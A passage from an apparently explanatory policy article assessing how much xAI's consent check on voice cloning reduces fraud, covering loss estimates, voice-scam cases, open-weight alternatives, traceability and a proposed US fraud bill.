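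The two figures come from different agencies and may overlap, so adding them could count some losses twice. Both also leave out losses that victims never report. Winters estimates that online scams of all kinds, including unreported ones, cost up to $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's total, but that estimate depends on assumptions about how many victims don't report their losses.

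Hassan's letters also cite a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion in annual US fraud losses by 2027. According to Biometric Update, the forecast starts from $12.3 billion in 2023. The FBI's total for all reported scams that year was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's starting figure almost certainly includes more than AI fraud. The $40 billion is better understood as a forecast for a much wider category of fraud, with AI as one cause of the growth.

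In 2024, Consumer Reports asked its members about scam calls that imitated the voice of someone they knew. One man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work believed a caller who sounded very much like his nephew and knew family details. Another member went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 and did not believe the teller who said the call was a scam. Nobody tested the audio, so some of the callers may have mimicked the voices without cloning them. Such scams existed long before voice cloning, and they work partly because frightened relatives don't listen critically.

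xAI's check could therefore prevent some unknown part of the fraud in these totals, mainly scams in which the victim knows the voice, such as calls from a supposed grandchild or a company's chief executive.

### Whether refused users go elsewhere

Even for those scams, the check reduces harm only if some of the people it refuses give up. The best reason to think they won't is that they can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, the model that needs three seconds of audio, is one of them. A developer can build a consent step into such a model's software, as Hugging Face suggests, but the person running the software can remove it. No supplier sees that person's requests or has an account it can close.

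Running a model used to take considerable skill, but it is getting easier. Hassan's letters cite a September 2025 study in which the security company NCC Group found that the tools for cloning a voice in real time were "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means". AI coding assistants have probably made it easier still since then. An organised fraud group that plans hundreds of calls could easily justify spending a day or two on setup.

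Advocates for stronger checks reply that scammers mostly use commercially available tools. Brookman testified that fraudsters did so in "the vast majority" of the cases he described, rather than building their own. Winters told a Senate committee that the problem extends well beyond overseas scam compounds and misused open-source AI, because companies openly sell tools that suit scammers.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Brookman's cases came largely from news reports and included fake reviews and celebrity videos as well as voice clones. Cases that reach the news may involve less careful offenders, whose tools are easier to identify. If scammers chose hosted services in 2024 because those services didn't vet users, that choice is little evidence of what they would do once the services began to refuse them.

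The best-documented case is the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, which told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the presidential primary. A political consultant hired a magician, who made the recording with ElevenLabs. Although they had a specific plan, they still used a convenient commercial service. A working speaker comparison would have hindered them, since neither had Biden's voice, but they might then have looked for another tool or hired a human impressionist.

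Extra steps and refusals probably matter more for people who act on impulse or out of a grudge. In Maryland, after a high school principal and athletic director discussed the director's poor work performance, the director reportedly used AI tools to fake a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. People like that have one target and aren't running a business, so some would lose interest or have second thoughts if the first service or two refused. Grace Gedye, who wrote Consumer Reports' assessment of the six services, made the suitably modest claim that companies can make unauthorised cloning "a bit harder".

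Audio made with a hosted service is also easier to trace. A company such as xAI has the customer's account, usually a payment record and possibly a log of requests, while a model run on a private computer may leave no record elsewhere. In the robocall case, the security company Pindrop identified the software from the audio, and the consultant later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. But the magician had also told NBC News about the job, so how much the technical tracing contributed is unclear. Tracing works less well if the customer used a false name and a stolen card, or if the audio carries no watermark.

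The number of unauthorised clones the check prevents depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people try to clone someone else's voice with Custom Voices, and the check refuses 950 of them. The table shows how many clones the check would prevent altogether, and how many a perfect check would prevent.

| Share of refused users who make the clone elsewhere | Prevented by a check that refuses 95% | Prevented by a perfect check |
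|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 100 |
| 50% | 475 | 500 |
| 10% | 855 | 900 |

If 90% go elsewhere, making the check perfect prevents only five more clones. Persuading more of them to give up would prevent far more, but xAI can't do that alone because it depends on how easy the alternatives are to use. The real share who go elsewhere is unknown and surely differs between a professional fraud group and an angry colleague.

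Speechify's API no longer accepts a typed name as proof of consent, which removes one easy alternative. Liveness checks are more common than they were in March 2025, but S5 Labs' claim at launch that they "are now the norm" is still too strong. Open-weight models limit what this trend can achieve, because they remain available no matter how many companies add a check.

Congress could speed up the process by requiring every hosted service to verify consent, but the main bill on AI impersonation, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, focuses on punishing fraudsters instead. Introduced in March 2026, it would make it a crime to use a digital impersonation to defraud someone, with up to three years in prison, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. It would also have NIST publish best practices for preventing and tracing such fraud. The penalty would apply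 to fraudsters whatever software they used, including open-weight models, which a rule for hosted services would not cover. But it would deter only those who expected to be caught, and many scammers operate from abroad.
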